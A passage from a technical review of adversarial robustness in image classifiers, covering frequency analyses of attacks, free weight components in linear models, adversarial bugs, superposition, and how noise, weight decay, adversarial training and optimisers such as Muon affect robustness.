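Findings on CIFAR-10 generalized poorly to other datasets. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which DCT frequencies in a perturbation most affected a network's output. These were high frequencies for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but low to middle frequencies for ImageNet and TinyImageNet (a smaller version with 64-pixel images). In concurrent work, Bernhard and colleagues also found that the frequencies depend on the dataset.

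Maiya and colleagues then randomly removed 90 per cent of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 2 points for CIFAR-10, 10 for TinyImageNet and 35 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 networks can evidently recognise objects from fine detail when most of the coarse structure is missing, and attacks on them are strongest at the frequencies that carry this detail. On the other two datasets, removing most of the highest frequencies made little or no difference. We would expect non-robust features to show this agreement between informative and vulnerable frequencies.

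The frequencies also depend on the architecture. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied low-pass filters with increasingly high cutoffs to attacked images. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent, then fell to zero as the filters let through higher frequencies. With only low frequencies, these networks were almost equally accurate on attacked and unattacked images. For vision transformers, the two accuracies already differed by 10 to 20 points at low frequencies, and the gap widened quickly through the middle frequencies. They conclude that attacks work through middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks, and through low and middle frequencies in transformers.

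The filtering test can understate the role of low frequencies, because a network that can't recognise heavily blurred images has little accuracy to lose under attack. In a similar test in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an ordinary ResNet-18 scored only 17.9 per cent on unattacked CIFAR-10 images that kept only the central 8 × 8 block of Fourier components, so no attack could lower its accuracy on them by more than 17.9 points. If transformers recognise blurred images better, this limit could explain part of the difference between the architectures.

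Chen, Yang and colleagues partly avoid the problem with a second test, which combines the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of the original, or the reverse, so the combined image stays sharp. On an ordinary ResNet-18, accuracy fell steadily as more of the spectrum came from the attacked image. They report this test only for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The broad contrast agrees with the earlier finding of Ortega Caro and colleagues, who linked it to the small filters of convolutional networks.

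### Why an attack's spectrum does not reveal a feature

The spectrum of an attack depends on the data, the model and the norm that limits the perturbation, and the three-pixel example shows all three effects. The table lists how an attack's energy divides among the flat, ramp and alternating patterns, in that order. The data don't constrain the weight on the alternating pattern, so the weight depends on the training method. Gradient descent gave it a value close to zero, and signGD gave it −4.30.

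| Budget | Free weight 0 | Free weight −4.30 |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | 20 / 80 / 0% | 17 / 70 / 13% |
| l∞ | 11 / 67 / 22% | 11 / 67 / 22% |
| l1 | 33 / 50 / 17% | 33 / 50 / 17% |

Under an l∞ budget, the attack is the same for both models. It uses only the signs of the pixel weights, so it puts 22 per cent of its energy into the free pattern even when the model's output does not depend on that pattern. Maiya and colleagues note that taking signs also leaks some low-frequency content into high frequencies in their own l∞ attacks. The l1 attack is also the same for both models, since it changes only the first pixel.

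An l2 attack follows the weights, but it puts disproportionate energy into weak frequencies. In the first model, the flat and ramp patterns contribute equally to the output on ordinary signals. The ramp is weaker, so it needs twice the weight to do this. Because the attack's energy grows with the square of the weight, 80 per cent of it goes into the ramp. Attacks on a network that used every frequency equally would therefore still be mostly high-frequency.

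Comparing models on the same data removes one of these influences. Huang and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained only on low-pass images that kept a quarter of their Fourier components. The low-pass network was 92.0 per cent accurate on unfiltered CIFAR-10 images, but an l∞ attack of size 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 0.05 per cent.

The low-pass network was almost completely vulnerable to attack. Most of the energy in the attacks lay inside the square of low frequencies that its training images had contained, and these frequencies carried information. Training did not constrain the network's weights outside the square. If the network had kept large weights there, an adversary could have exploited them, and taking signs would have added to the energy outside the square.

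Averaging attacks over several models cancels some of what is specific to each model. Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, compared attacks with the fine detail in the image, which they extracted with a filter that responds to differences between neighbouring pixels. The cosine similarity between attack and detail was close to zero for a single network and about −0.2 for the average of attacks on ten networks, which means the average attack slightly blurs the image.

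Random perturbations of this size would have a similarity of about 0.003, so the relationship is real. The networks share a weakness related to the image's own detail, but with a cosine of 0.2, that detail accounts for only 4 per cent (0.2 squared) of the averaged perturbation's energy.

### Natural jammers

Unmodified photographs avoid the influence of the norm, because no adversary chooses a perturbation. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Only the adversarially trained network was right on 2,140 images, and only the ordinary network was right on another 5,002. Zhang and colleagues call the 2,140 images jammed, because they hypothesize that non-robust features in them mislead the ordinary network.

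A low-pass filter with a limit of 50 cycles per image, out of a possible 112, corrected the ordinary network's answer on 31.8 per cent of the jammed images. On the images that only the ordinary network had classified correctly, a filter with a limit of 30 cycles reduced its accuracy from 100 to 23.7 per cent. High-frequency detail can thus cause errors on some photographs and be needed to classify others correctly.

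Accuracy on the jammed images was zero by construction and could only rise, which makes the 31.8 per cent less impressive. The filter corrected about 680 of these images but caused errors on about 4,900 of the 33,071 images that both networks had originally classified correctly. Cropping 2 per cent from the edges and resizing moved 738 images out of the jammed set and 873 others into it. Some of the images the filter corrected were probably close to a decision boundary, where almost any small change could have corrected them.

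Zhang and colleagues tested whether the high frequencies were enough to cause the error by combining the high frequencies of a jammed image with the low frequencies of an image that both networks classified correctly. The ordinary network gave the combined image the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.1 per cent expected from a random choice among 1,000 classes. When they recombined a jammed image's own high and low frequencies, the network repeated the original error 99.9 per cent of the time, which confirms that the procedure itself does no damage.

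Zhang and colleagues infer that high-frequency detail misleads the network only when it is precisely aligned with the rest of the image. This fits Springer and colleagues' view that non-robust features are tied to larger patterns. But the transplant doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. In a linear model, the high frequencies add a fixed amount to each class score, whatever image they are in. That amount could change the answer when the scores are close, yet be too small to change it on an image that two networks classify correctly. Transplanting the high frequencies into images with equally uncertain answers would be a stricter test.

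These high frequencies appear in unmodified photographs, so they are not free components. They could still be weakly constrained components with useless weights, whose noise causes a few errors that a low-pass filter can correct.

The errors also depend heavily on the model. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between two jammed sets as the number of images in both divided by the number in either. The overlap between architectures was typically below 0.15, compared with about 0.02 for random sets of the same size. Even between networks of the same architecture, it was only 0.40 to 0.47 when they were adversarially trained on attacks of different strengths. Most jammed images are therefore not misleading in themselves.

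### Attacks that use no predictive feature

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks may not exploit useful features. They cite an attack by Nakkiran (2019) designed to fool one network without fooling others of the same kind. Training a new network on these attacked images did not produce a good classifier.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on ordinary attacks scored 62.0 per cent with random targets and 33.4 per cent with fixed ones. Those trained on attacks that fooled only one network scored 11.3 and 7.8 per cent, about chance. Small random rotations, crops and colour changes restored the correct label for 86 per cent of images from the single-network attacks, compared with 4.5 per cent for ordinary attacks.

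Crawford and colleagues call attacks of this kind adversarial bugs and propose a way to recognise them without training a new network each time. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and average their outputs. They then measure how far the attack moves this average, using the Jensen–Shannon distance between probability distributions, and divide by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the attack also changes the class the other networks predict, while a score near 0 means that it exploits a weakness specific to the attacked network.

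| Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.01 | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Bugs are common among the smallest attacks and almost absent at 8/255, the budget that most CIFAR-10 studies use. The weaknesses may still be there at 8/255, because the attack keeps increasing the loss for 100 steps. With a large budget, it can go on to change useful features even if a bug would have been enough to change the label.

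Training also affects the two weaknesses differently. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At 1/255, the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 fell from 64.3 to 27.8 per cent, and accuracy under attack rose to 79.1 per cent. But the average l2 perturbation needed to change useful features was 0.38, the same as with ordinary training.

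Free components could be responsible for some of the bugs. Under SGD, which Crawford and colleagues used, leftover weights come from the random initialisation and differ between copies, so an attack on them would fool only one network and score near 0. An optimiser like signGD could make the score misleading. In the three-pixel run, the free weight moved by −4.32 regardless of its small starting value, so every copy would end with nearly the same free weight, and an attack on it would fool them all, as an attack on a useful feature would. The method therefore separates weaknesses shared between copies from those specific to one, but it doesn't show that the shared ones are predictive.

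Researchers also disagree about what should count as a useful feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a useful feature should help under different kinds of training. Zhang and colleagues report that it concludes non-robust features are shortcuts that help only in supervised learning, where the model trains on labels. Such a shortcut still predicts the label, so it is not a free component.

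### Superposition as a rival explanation

A network can also be fragile when every input it uses is informative. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) attribute some attacks to the way networks store information. A layer with m dimensions can represent more than m features if their directions are not all at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. The features then interfere with each other, so activating one partly activates or suppresses others.

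Suppose a network receives four numbers, x₁ to x₄, each giving the evidence for one class, and must pick the class with the most evidence. It stores the numbers in two dimensions, with classes 1 and 3 in opposite directions along one and classes 2 and 4 in opposite directions along the other. The score for class 1 is then x₁ − x₃, and the score for class 2 is x₂ − x₄. For the input (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), these scores are 0.4 and 0, and the network correctly picks class 1.

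An adversary can lower x₁ and x₄ by 0.11 and raise x₂ and x₃ by 0.11. The input becomes (0.49, 0.31, 0.31, 0.09), in which class 1 still has the most evidence. But class 1's score is now 0.18 and class 2's is 0.22, so the network picks class 2. Half of the attack's energy changed the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which should not have affected the choice.

Stevinson and colleagues trained small linear networks on a task of this kind, for which they could calculate the best attack exactly. Attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Superposition can also explain why attacks transfer between models. When correlations in the inputs led separately trained networks to the same arrangement, 98 per cent of attacks transferred, compared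 with 5 per cent for uncorrelated inputs.

In this task with uncorrelated inputs, every input has the same variance and contributes evidence for some class, so none is unconstrained or weakly constrained. The attack works because it combines inputs in a way that is rare in the data, where most inputs are zero at any one time. Average energy does not measure how rare a combination is. The theory also makes no prediction about frequency, since a stored feature can respond to coarse or fine patterns.

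The evidence from image classifiers is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, and tested whether the overlap between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes. The correlation was 0.89 when that layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis had already proposed a link between the two in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). Stevinson and colleagues write that Gorton and Lewis showed that changing the amount of superposition can control a network's vulnerability.

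Weight decay might help to distinguish superposition from free components as the source of fragility. In a linear model, it shrinks free weights and so improves robustness to l2 attacks. In transformers without the narrow layer, Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced the internal representation from 29 effective dimensions to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. More weight decay should therefore reduce fragility from free components but could increase fragility from superposition.

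## Ways to constrain the free components, and their costs

The simplest remedy is to start every weight at zero. This works for gradient descent, which never moves a free weight, but signGD would still move the free weight in the three-pixel example to about −4.3.

### Smaller starting weights in networks

A ReLU network cannot start with first-layer weights of exactly zero. No neuron would be active, every first-layer slope would be zero and training would never begin. The weights have to start small and random, and Melamed and colleagues calculate how much a smaller start helps. If the initial entries have standard deviation β, the part of the network's gradient at right angles to the data is very likely to be no longer than

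β√(2kℓ/m),

where k of the m neurons are active and the data leave ℓ of the d input dimensions empty.

Reducing β from the usual 1/√d to 1/(d√2) makes the leftover gradient 78 times shorter for CIFAR-10-sized inputs. In the earlier example, with 2,856 empty dimensions and half the neurons active, its typical length falls from 0.68 to 0.009. For an output of 5, the estimated distance to the boundary in those directions rises from 7 to about 575, roughly ten times the length of the input.

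Weight decay has the same effect, but more slowly. Each step multiplies a leftover weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the strength of the penalty, and nothing else in gradient descent changes that weight. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, shrinking it 78-fold takes about 87,000 steps, or 223 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. Momentum of 0.9 makes each step about ten times as effective, so the same shrinkage takes about 22 passes.

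Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in three-layer networks. They used random points on a sphere that occupied 28 of 784 dimensions, and MNIST digits reduced to their 32 strongest directions. Dividing the initial first-layer weights by larger factors increased the perturbation needed for attacks at right angles to the data and for unrestricted attacks, but hardly changed it for attacks within the data's directions. This limits the benefit because an unrestricted attack never needs a larger perturbation than the best attack within those directions.

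### Training noise as a ridge penalty

Adding random noise to the training inputs puts energy into every frequency, so no component stays free. Suppose each component of the noise is independent, with mean zero and variance v, and the target stays the same. The noise adds ⟨n, w⟩ to the model's output, which averages to zero and has variance v‖w‖². The expected loss is therefore

½ Σ σᵢ²(wᵢ − wᵢ*)² + ½v‖w‖².

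The second term is a ridge penalty. Setting the slope for each weight to zero gives

wᵢ = σᵢ²wᵢ* / (σᵢ² + v).

This is the shrinkage rule from Dohmatob and Scetbon's robust regression, with v in place of ε². It removes free weights but also shrinks useful ones. The table applies it to the three-pixel example, with variances (0.01, 0.0025, 0) and true weights (5, 10, 0). The last column assumes gradient descent with a step size of 0.01.

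| Noise variance v | Weights | Standard risk | Adversarial risk, ε = 0.01 | Adversarial risk, ε = √2 | Steps to halve a free weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 10, c) | 0 | 0.0063 if c = 0 | 125 if c = 0 | never |
| 0.00001 | (5.00, 9.96, 0) | 0.000002 | 0.0064 | 124 | 6.9 million |
| 0.0001 | (4.95, 9.62, 0) | 0.0002 | 0.0078 | 117 | 690,000 |
| 0.001 | (4.55, 7.14, 0) | 0.0112 | 0.0249 | 73 | 69,000 |

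Noise of variance 0.001 lowers the adversarial risk only when ε is above 0.047, which is 42 per cent of the length of a typical signal. At ε = √2, the budget Ma and colleagues used, it cuts the risk by about 42 per cent, but that budget is far longer than a typical signal. At ε = 0.01, it makes the risk four times as high.

Error in the ramp pattern's weight accounts for 91 per cent of the new standard risk. The ramp has a quarter of the flat pattern's energy, so it loses 29 per cent of its weight while the flat pattern loses 9 per cent. This much noise helps only if the free weight was large to begin with. At ε = 0.01, it helps a model with weights (5, 10, c) if c is above about 19. Weaker noise adds less standard risk but takes longer to remove the free weight. Hao and Zhang proved a harsher version of this trade-off for ridge penalties in models that fit noisy labels exactly.

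Noise also corrects the free weight that signGD learns. Without noise, signGD stopped at a free weight of −4.3. The noisy objective has a slope of about 0.004 there, much larger than the slopes that the oscillating flat weight produces. With exact slopes and a step size of 0.01, signGD keeps lowering the noisy objective until the free weight is within about 0.2 of zero.

If we knew which components were free, we could add noise only to them. Giving each component its own noise variance vᵢ replaces v with vᵢ in the formula, so adding noise only to the alternating pattern gives (5, 10, 0) without reducing accuracy. The components of photographs can't be separated this cleanly, because even the weakest frequencies carry some energy and, at least on CIFAR-10, some information about the label.

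### Adversarial training penalises the same weights

Because adversarial training uses attacked inputs, it minimises the adversarial risk directly. In the linear model with an l2 budget, the slope of that risk for component i is

(1 + ε√(2/π)·‖w‖/s) · σᵢ²(wᵢ − wᵢ*) + (ε² + ε√(2/π)·s/‖w‖) · wᵢ,

where s is again the typical size of the model's error on ordinary signals. For a free component only the second part remains, and it always pushes the weight towards zero. The push is at least as strong as that of noise with variance ε².

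The useful weights shrink less than they do under noise. The ratio of the second bracket to the first acts as a ridge penalty on them. As the model's errors shrink, s approaches zero, the first bracket grows without limit and the ratio goes to zero. The pull on the free weights remains, but the pull on the useful ones becomes negligible by comparison.

In the three-pixel example, the best weights under adversarial training depend on the perturbation budget ε. Below ε = 0.043, they are exactly (5, 10, 0). Between 0.043 and 0.099, they are ridge weights. At ε = 0.07, for example, they are about (2.8, 2.5, 0), with an adversarial risk of 0.22, compared with 0.31 for (5, 10, 0) and 0.25 for the zero model. Above 0.099, they are all zero, because the adversary could add more error than any nonzero weights would remove. Adversarial training at ε = √2 would therefore discard the signal.

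Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies SGD in this kind of training. If the ratio ‖w‖/s converges, the weights converge in high dimensions to a ridge solution whose penalty is the limit of the effective penalty. Adversarial training also makes optimisation harder. In ordinary least squares without label noise, a small enough constant learning rate always brings the weights closer to the optimum. Sabelli shows that no constant rate guarantees this in adversarial training, because the largest safe learning rate falls to zero at the optimum.

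Adversarial training also adapts to the norm of the attack, whereas noise and ridge penalties always push a free weight to zero. For the three-pixel signals, minimising the adversarial risk under a small l∞ budget on the pixels would move the free weight to 3.54, the most robust value for that budget.

### When the optimiser favours the wrong norm

These results assume unlimited data. With a finite training set, many classifiers can withstand every allowed attack on every training example, and the training method determines which one is learned. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) study linear classifiers trained with exponential loss and very small steps. They prove that steepest descent in a given norm approaches the classifier with the smallest weights in that norm, among those that classify all the attacked examples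 correctly. Gradient descent is steepest descent in the l2 norm, so it leads to weights with a small l2 norm even if the attacks have an l∞ budget.

This preference can make robustness on new data much harder to achieve. Tsilivis and colleagues compare upper bounds on the error under attack for classifiers with small l1 and small l2 norms. For an l∞ budget ε, m training examples and d features, the parts of the bounds that differ are 1/(2√m) times

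- max‖x‖∞ · ‖w*‖₁ · √(2 log 2d) + ε‖w*‖₁ for a small l1 norm
- max‖x‖₂ · ‖w*‖₂ + ε√d · ‖w*‖₂ for a small l2 norm.

Suppose that only 10 of 10,000 features are non-zero, both in the inputs and in the true weights, and that each non-zero entry has size 1. Without an attack, the two expressions are 44.5 and 10, which favours l2. At ε = 0.5 they are 49.5 and 168, so l2 is now worse. The l2 preference was harmless in ordinary training but becomes harmful under attack, because a small l2 norm still permits many tiny weights on irrelevant features, and Suggala and colleagues' l∞ attack exploits these weights.

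Matching the weight norm to the attack does not always give the best bound. If the true weights are dense and the inputs are sparse, the bound for l2 is better even against l∞ attacks. If both are dense, the two bounds are similar once the budget is large. Photographs are probably closest to the second case, since nearly all their pixels are non-zero and a smooth pattern needs weights on many pixels. The bounds are only upper limits on the error, but they are consistent with simulations on Gaussian data, in which gradient descent could do worse than coordinate descent under l∞ attacks while doing about as well without them.

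Changing how the model represents its weights can have the same effect as changing the optimiser. Tsilivis and colleagues wrote each weight as the difference of two squares, which leaves the set of possible linear models unchanged. Gradient descent on this version produced a model that was more robust on new data. In deep networks too, they found evidence that the training algorithm matters more as the attack budget grows.

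### Muon in adversarial training

In ordinary training, Muon's first-layer updates have no component at the free frequencies. Training on attacked images can introduce gradients at those frequencies, and orthogonalisation would then enlarge even a faint one to full size. This could remove leftover weights quickly or amplify noise.

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Muon with SGD and AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. The table gives the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 under l∞ attacks of size 8/255, after training against such attacks. Each figure comes from the point in training when the network was most robust. WRN stands for wide residual network and ViT for vision transformer.

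| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8% | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| WRN-34-10 | 44.1% | 42.5% | 46.7% |
| WRN-34-20 | 41.1% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| ViT-B | 31.0% | 12.1% | 30.4% |
| ViT-L | 34.3% | 12.9% | 31.8% |

Muon did best on the wide convolutional networks, and SGD did best on the smaller one and on the transformers. On ImageNet, after training against both l∞ and l1 attacks, accuracy under l∞ attack was 22.2 per cent with SGD, 19.0 with Muon and 7.6 with AdamW. Muon and AdamW needed an initial learning rate of 0.0001 on ImageNet, compared with 1.0 for SGD, and Yan and colleagues think that more tuning could change the ranking.

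AdamW's poor results resemble the gap that Ma and colleagues found after ordinary training, but much of its deficit here arose because it learned the task itself poorly. Even without an attack, its accuracy was 69.9 per cent on WRN-34-10, against 80.0 for SGD, and only 17.9 per cent on ViT-B.

Yan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for Muon's stability. Each update has a spectral norm of about 1 before the learning rate η scales it, so with weight decay λ, a layer's spectral norm cannot exceed the larger of its starting value and about 1/λ. At their weight decay of 0.0005, a layer could amplify a perturbation about 2,000-fold without exceeding this bound, so the bound cannot explain the measured robustness. They describe it as a structural property, not a tight guarantee.

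The advantage can also disappear late in training. When WRN-34-20 was trained with Muon against l∞ and l1 attacks, its accuracy under l1 attack fell from a peak of 47.7 per cent to 11.1 per cent at the end. ViT-B's accuracy under l∞ attack fell from 30.4 to 19.9 per cent, a larger drop than with SGD. Sharpness-aware minimisation was steadier on ViT-B and often more robust than Muon, although it took 12 per cent longer in one timed comparison.

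### Losses on low-frequency corruptions

Training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training also change which informative frequencies a network uses. Yin and colleagues compared networks trained in these two ways with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. In Fourier heat maps, both methods greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest frequencies. When noise was limited to the central 3 × 3 block of Fourier components, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

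A linear model shows the same trade-off when two frequencies carry the same information. Suppose the high-frequency component x₁ is always a tenth of the low-frequency component x₀, and the target equals x₀. The weights (0.5, 5) fit perfectly, since 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 1. Training with a little noise leads to roughly the shortest weight vector that fits, which is about (0.99, 0.099). Changing x₁ alone then moves the output about a fiftieth as much as before, but changing x₀ alone moves it about twice as much.

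Some natural corruptions, such as fog and reduced contrast, mainly affect low frequencies. Yin and colleagues cite earlier results in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast reduction from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent. In their own tests, noise training and adversarial training generally helped most against mainly high-frequency corruptions and lowered accuracy on mainly low-frequency ones. Networks given only low-pass images showed the same pattern.

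Training on low-frequency noise as well can make a network less accurate on fog. Yin and colleagues added random noise to the training images, with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The resulting network was more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy was 90.9 per cent on the mildest fog and 46.3 per cent on the thickest, compared with 96.1 and 74.3 for the ordinary network. Matching a corruption's average spectrum is therefore not enough to make a network robust to it. Fog has structure that random noise lacks, and training on low-frequency noise makes the network rely less on the coarse shapes that remain visible through fog.

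The losses can be avoided. In the same tests, AutoAugment, a varied set of image transformations chosen to improve ordinary accuracy, increased robustness to nearly every corruption.

### Weight decay outside the linear model

Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, found that weight decay made a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 more sensitive to Gaussian noise. Weight decay of 0.001 raised accuracy on unmodified images from 92.0 to 94.5 per cent, and by more than 6 points on images with reduced resolution, but accuracy fell faster as Gaussian noise increased than it did without weight decay. The linear model implies the opposite, because in that model a ridge penalty has the same effect as training noise.

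Lu argues that weight decay acts as a low-pass filter, which makes the network depend too heavily on low frequencies that the noise also corrupts. The evidence for the filter is that high-frequency energy in the first layer's weights grew to 5.5 times its initial value without weight decay but only 2.4 times with it. But this measure uses absolute energy, so it would also be lower if weight decay shrank all first-layer weights by the same proportion, without favouring any frequency.

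The explanation also fits poorly with the results of Yin and colleagues, whose networks tolerated noise better when they relied more on low frequencies. Batch normalisation may be a better explanation. In a standard ResNet-18, it cancels most of the effect of shrinking a filter's weights, so weight decay does not necessarily reduce the network's response to noise as it does in a linear model. Lu tested one architecture on one dataset and examined only the first layer, so the cause remains uncertain.

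### Does moving to lower frequencies make a network robust?

Adversarially trained networks respond less to high frequencies, but teaching a network to rely on lower frequencies may not be enough to replace adversarial training. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) examined the internal features of a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. A simple classifier built on these features had low sensitivity to high frequencies, much like an adversarially trained network. However, it was more robust than an ordinary classifier only against small attacks, and it needed adversarial training to be competitive. The features did help as an additional training signal, because they were more varied than those that adversarial training produces by itself.

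Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested the shortcut directly. They used ResNet-18 networks that an earlier project had trained both to classify images and to match recordings of human brain activity. Matching brain areas at later stages of visual processing had made the networks more robust. To measure which frequencies each network relied on, they attacked it with an l∞ budget of 4/255 and calculated the share of the perturbations' energy in each frequency band. They compared changes in these shares with gains in robustness across ten networks, seven matched to brain areas and three controls.

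| Frequency band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The band from 28 to 56 cycles is close to one that earlier experiments identified as critical for human object recognition. A correlation of 0.98 means that ranking the ten networks by their share in this band gives almost the same order as ranking them by robustness, with perhaps two pairs of neighbours swapped. The shares add up to 100 per cent, so a rise in one band forces a fall elsewhere, and the four correlations are not independent evidence. Attacks under the l2 norm gave similar profiles, so the l∞ norm is less likely to have produced the pattern.

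To test whether the frequencies caused the robustness, Shao and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 50 ImageNet classes. They replaced 30 or 50 per cent of the training images with versions in which only a chosen frequency band was intact. Outside that band, they kept each wave's strength but randomised its phase (its position in the image). This preserves the energy at every frequency but destroys the shapes that the waves form together.

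The linear model shows why scrambling a component steers a network more effectively than blurring. If a fraction p of the training examples have component i replaced by an unrelated value of the same variance, while the target stays the same, the slope of the expected loss is σᵢ²(wᵢ − (1 − p)wᵢ*). The best weight therefore falls to (1 − p)wᵢ*, which is half of wᵢ* when p = 0.5. If a filter sets the component to zero in those examples instead, the loss on them does not depend on wᵢ, and the best weight remains wᵢ*. Consistent with this, Shao and colleagues found that training on filtered images shifted frequency reliance less precisely than training on scrambled ones and did not improve robustness.

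They measured accuracy under l∞ attacks of seven sizes, from 1/255 to 7/255, and averaged the results over five networks per condition. Steering towards the 28-to-56 band made networks less robust than ordinary training did, and stronger steering reduced robustness further. Steering towards low frequencies left robustness unchanged or improved it slightly. Steering towards both, which came closest to the profile of the brain-matched networks, reduced robustness.

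The published settings weaken the result for the middle band. They centre the preserved band at 2^4.5, or about 23 cycles per image, and preserve less than a fifth of the original phase information at 40 cycles, the middle of the band with the 0.98 correlation. If the experiment used those settings, it mostly steered the networks towards a neighbouring band. But the measured profiles showed greater reliance on the intended band, so the settings may be misprinted.

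The low-frequency result does not have this problem. For a fairer comparison, Shao and colleagues retrained networks in two low-frequency conditions with nearly the same recipe as the brain-matched networks, including pretrained starting weights. The first condition preserved only frequencies below 3.5 cycles and used scrambled versions for 80 per cent of the images. Its network shifted towards low frequencies about twice as much as the brain-matched networks, but was no more robust than any of them. The second used a mixture of wider low-pass bands. Its network shifted up to four times as much, but was only as robust as a brain-matched network that had barely shifted.

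A final test scrambled one band at a time. Scrambling the middle band reduced robustness, but scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. Both bands therefore contain information that helps robustness, even though concentrating on either brings little or no benefit.

These experiments are evidence against low-frequency reliance as the main source of robustness, but they provide little evidence about free components. Scrambling has no effect at a frequency with no energy, because when σᵢ² is zero, the slope above is zero for every value of wᵢ. The networks were also trained using SGD with weight decay, which would already keep leftover weights small. The frequency profiles show only how a network's sensitivity is distributed across frequencies, not its overall size.
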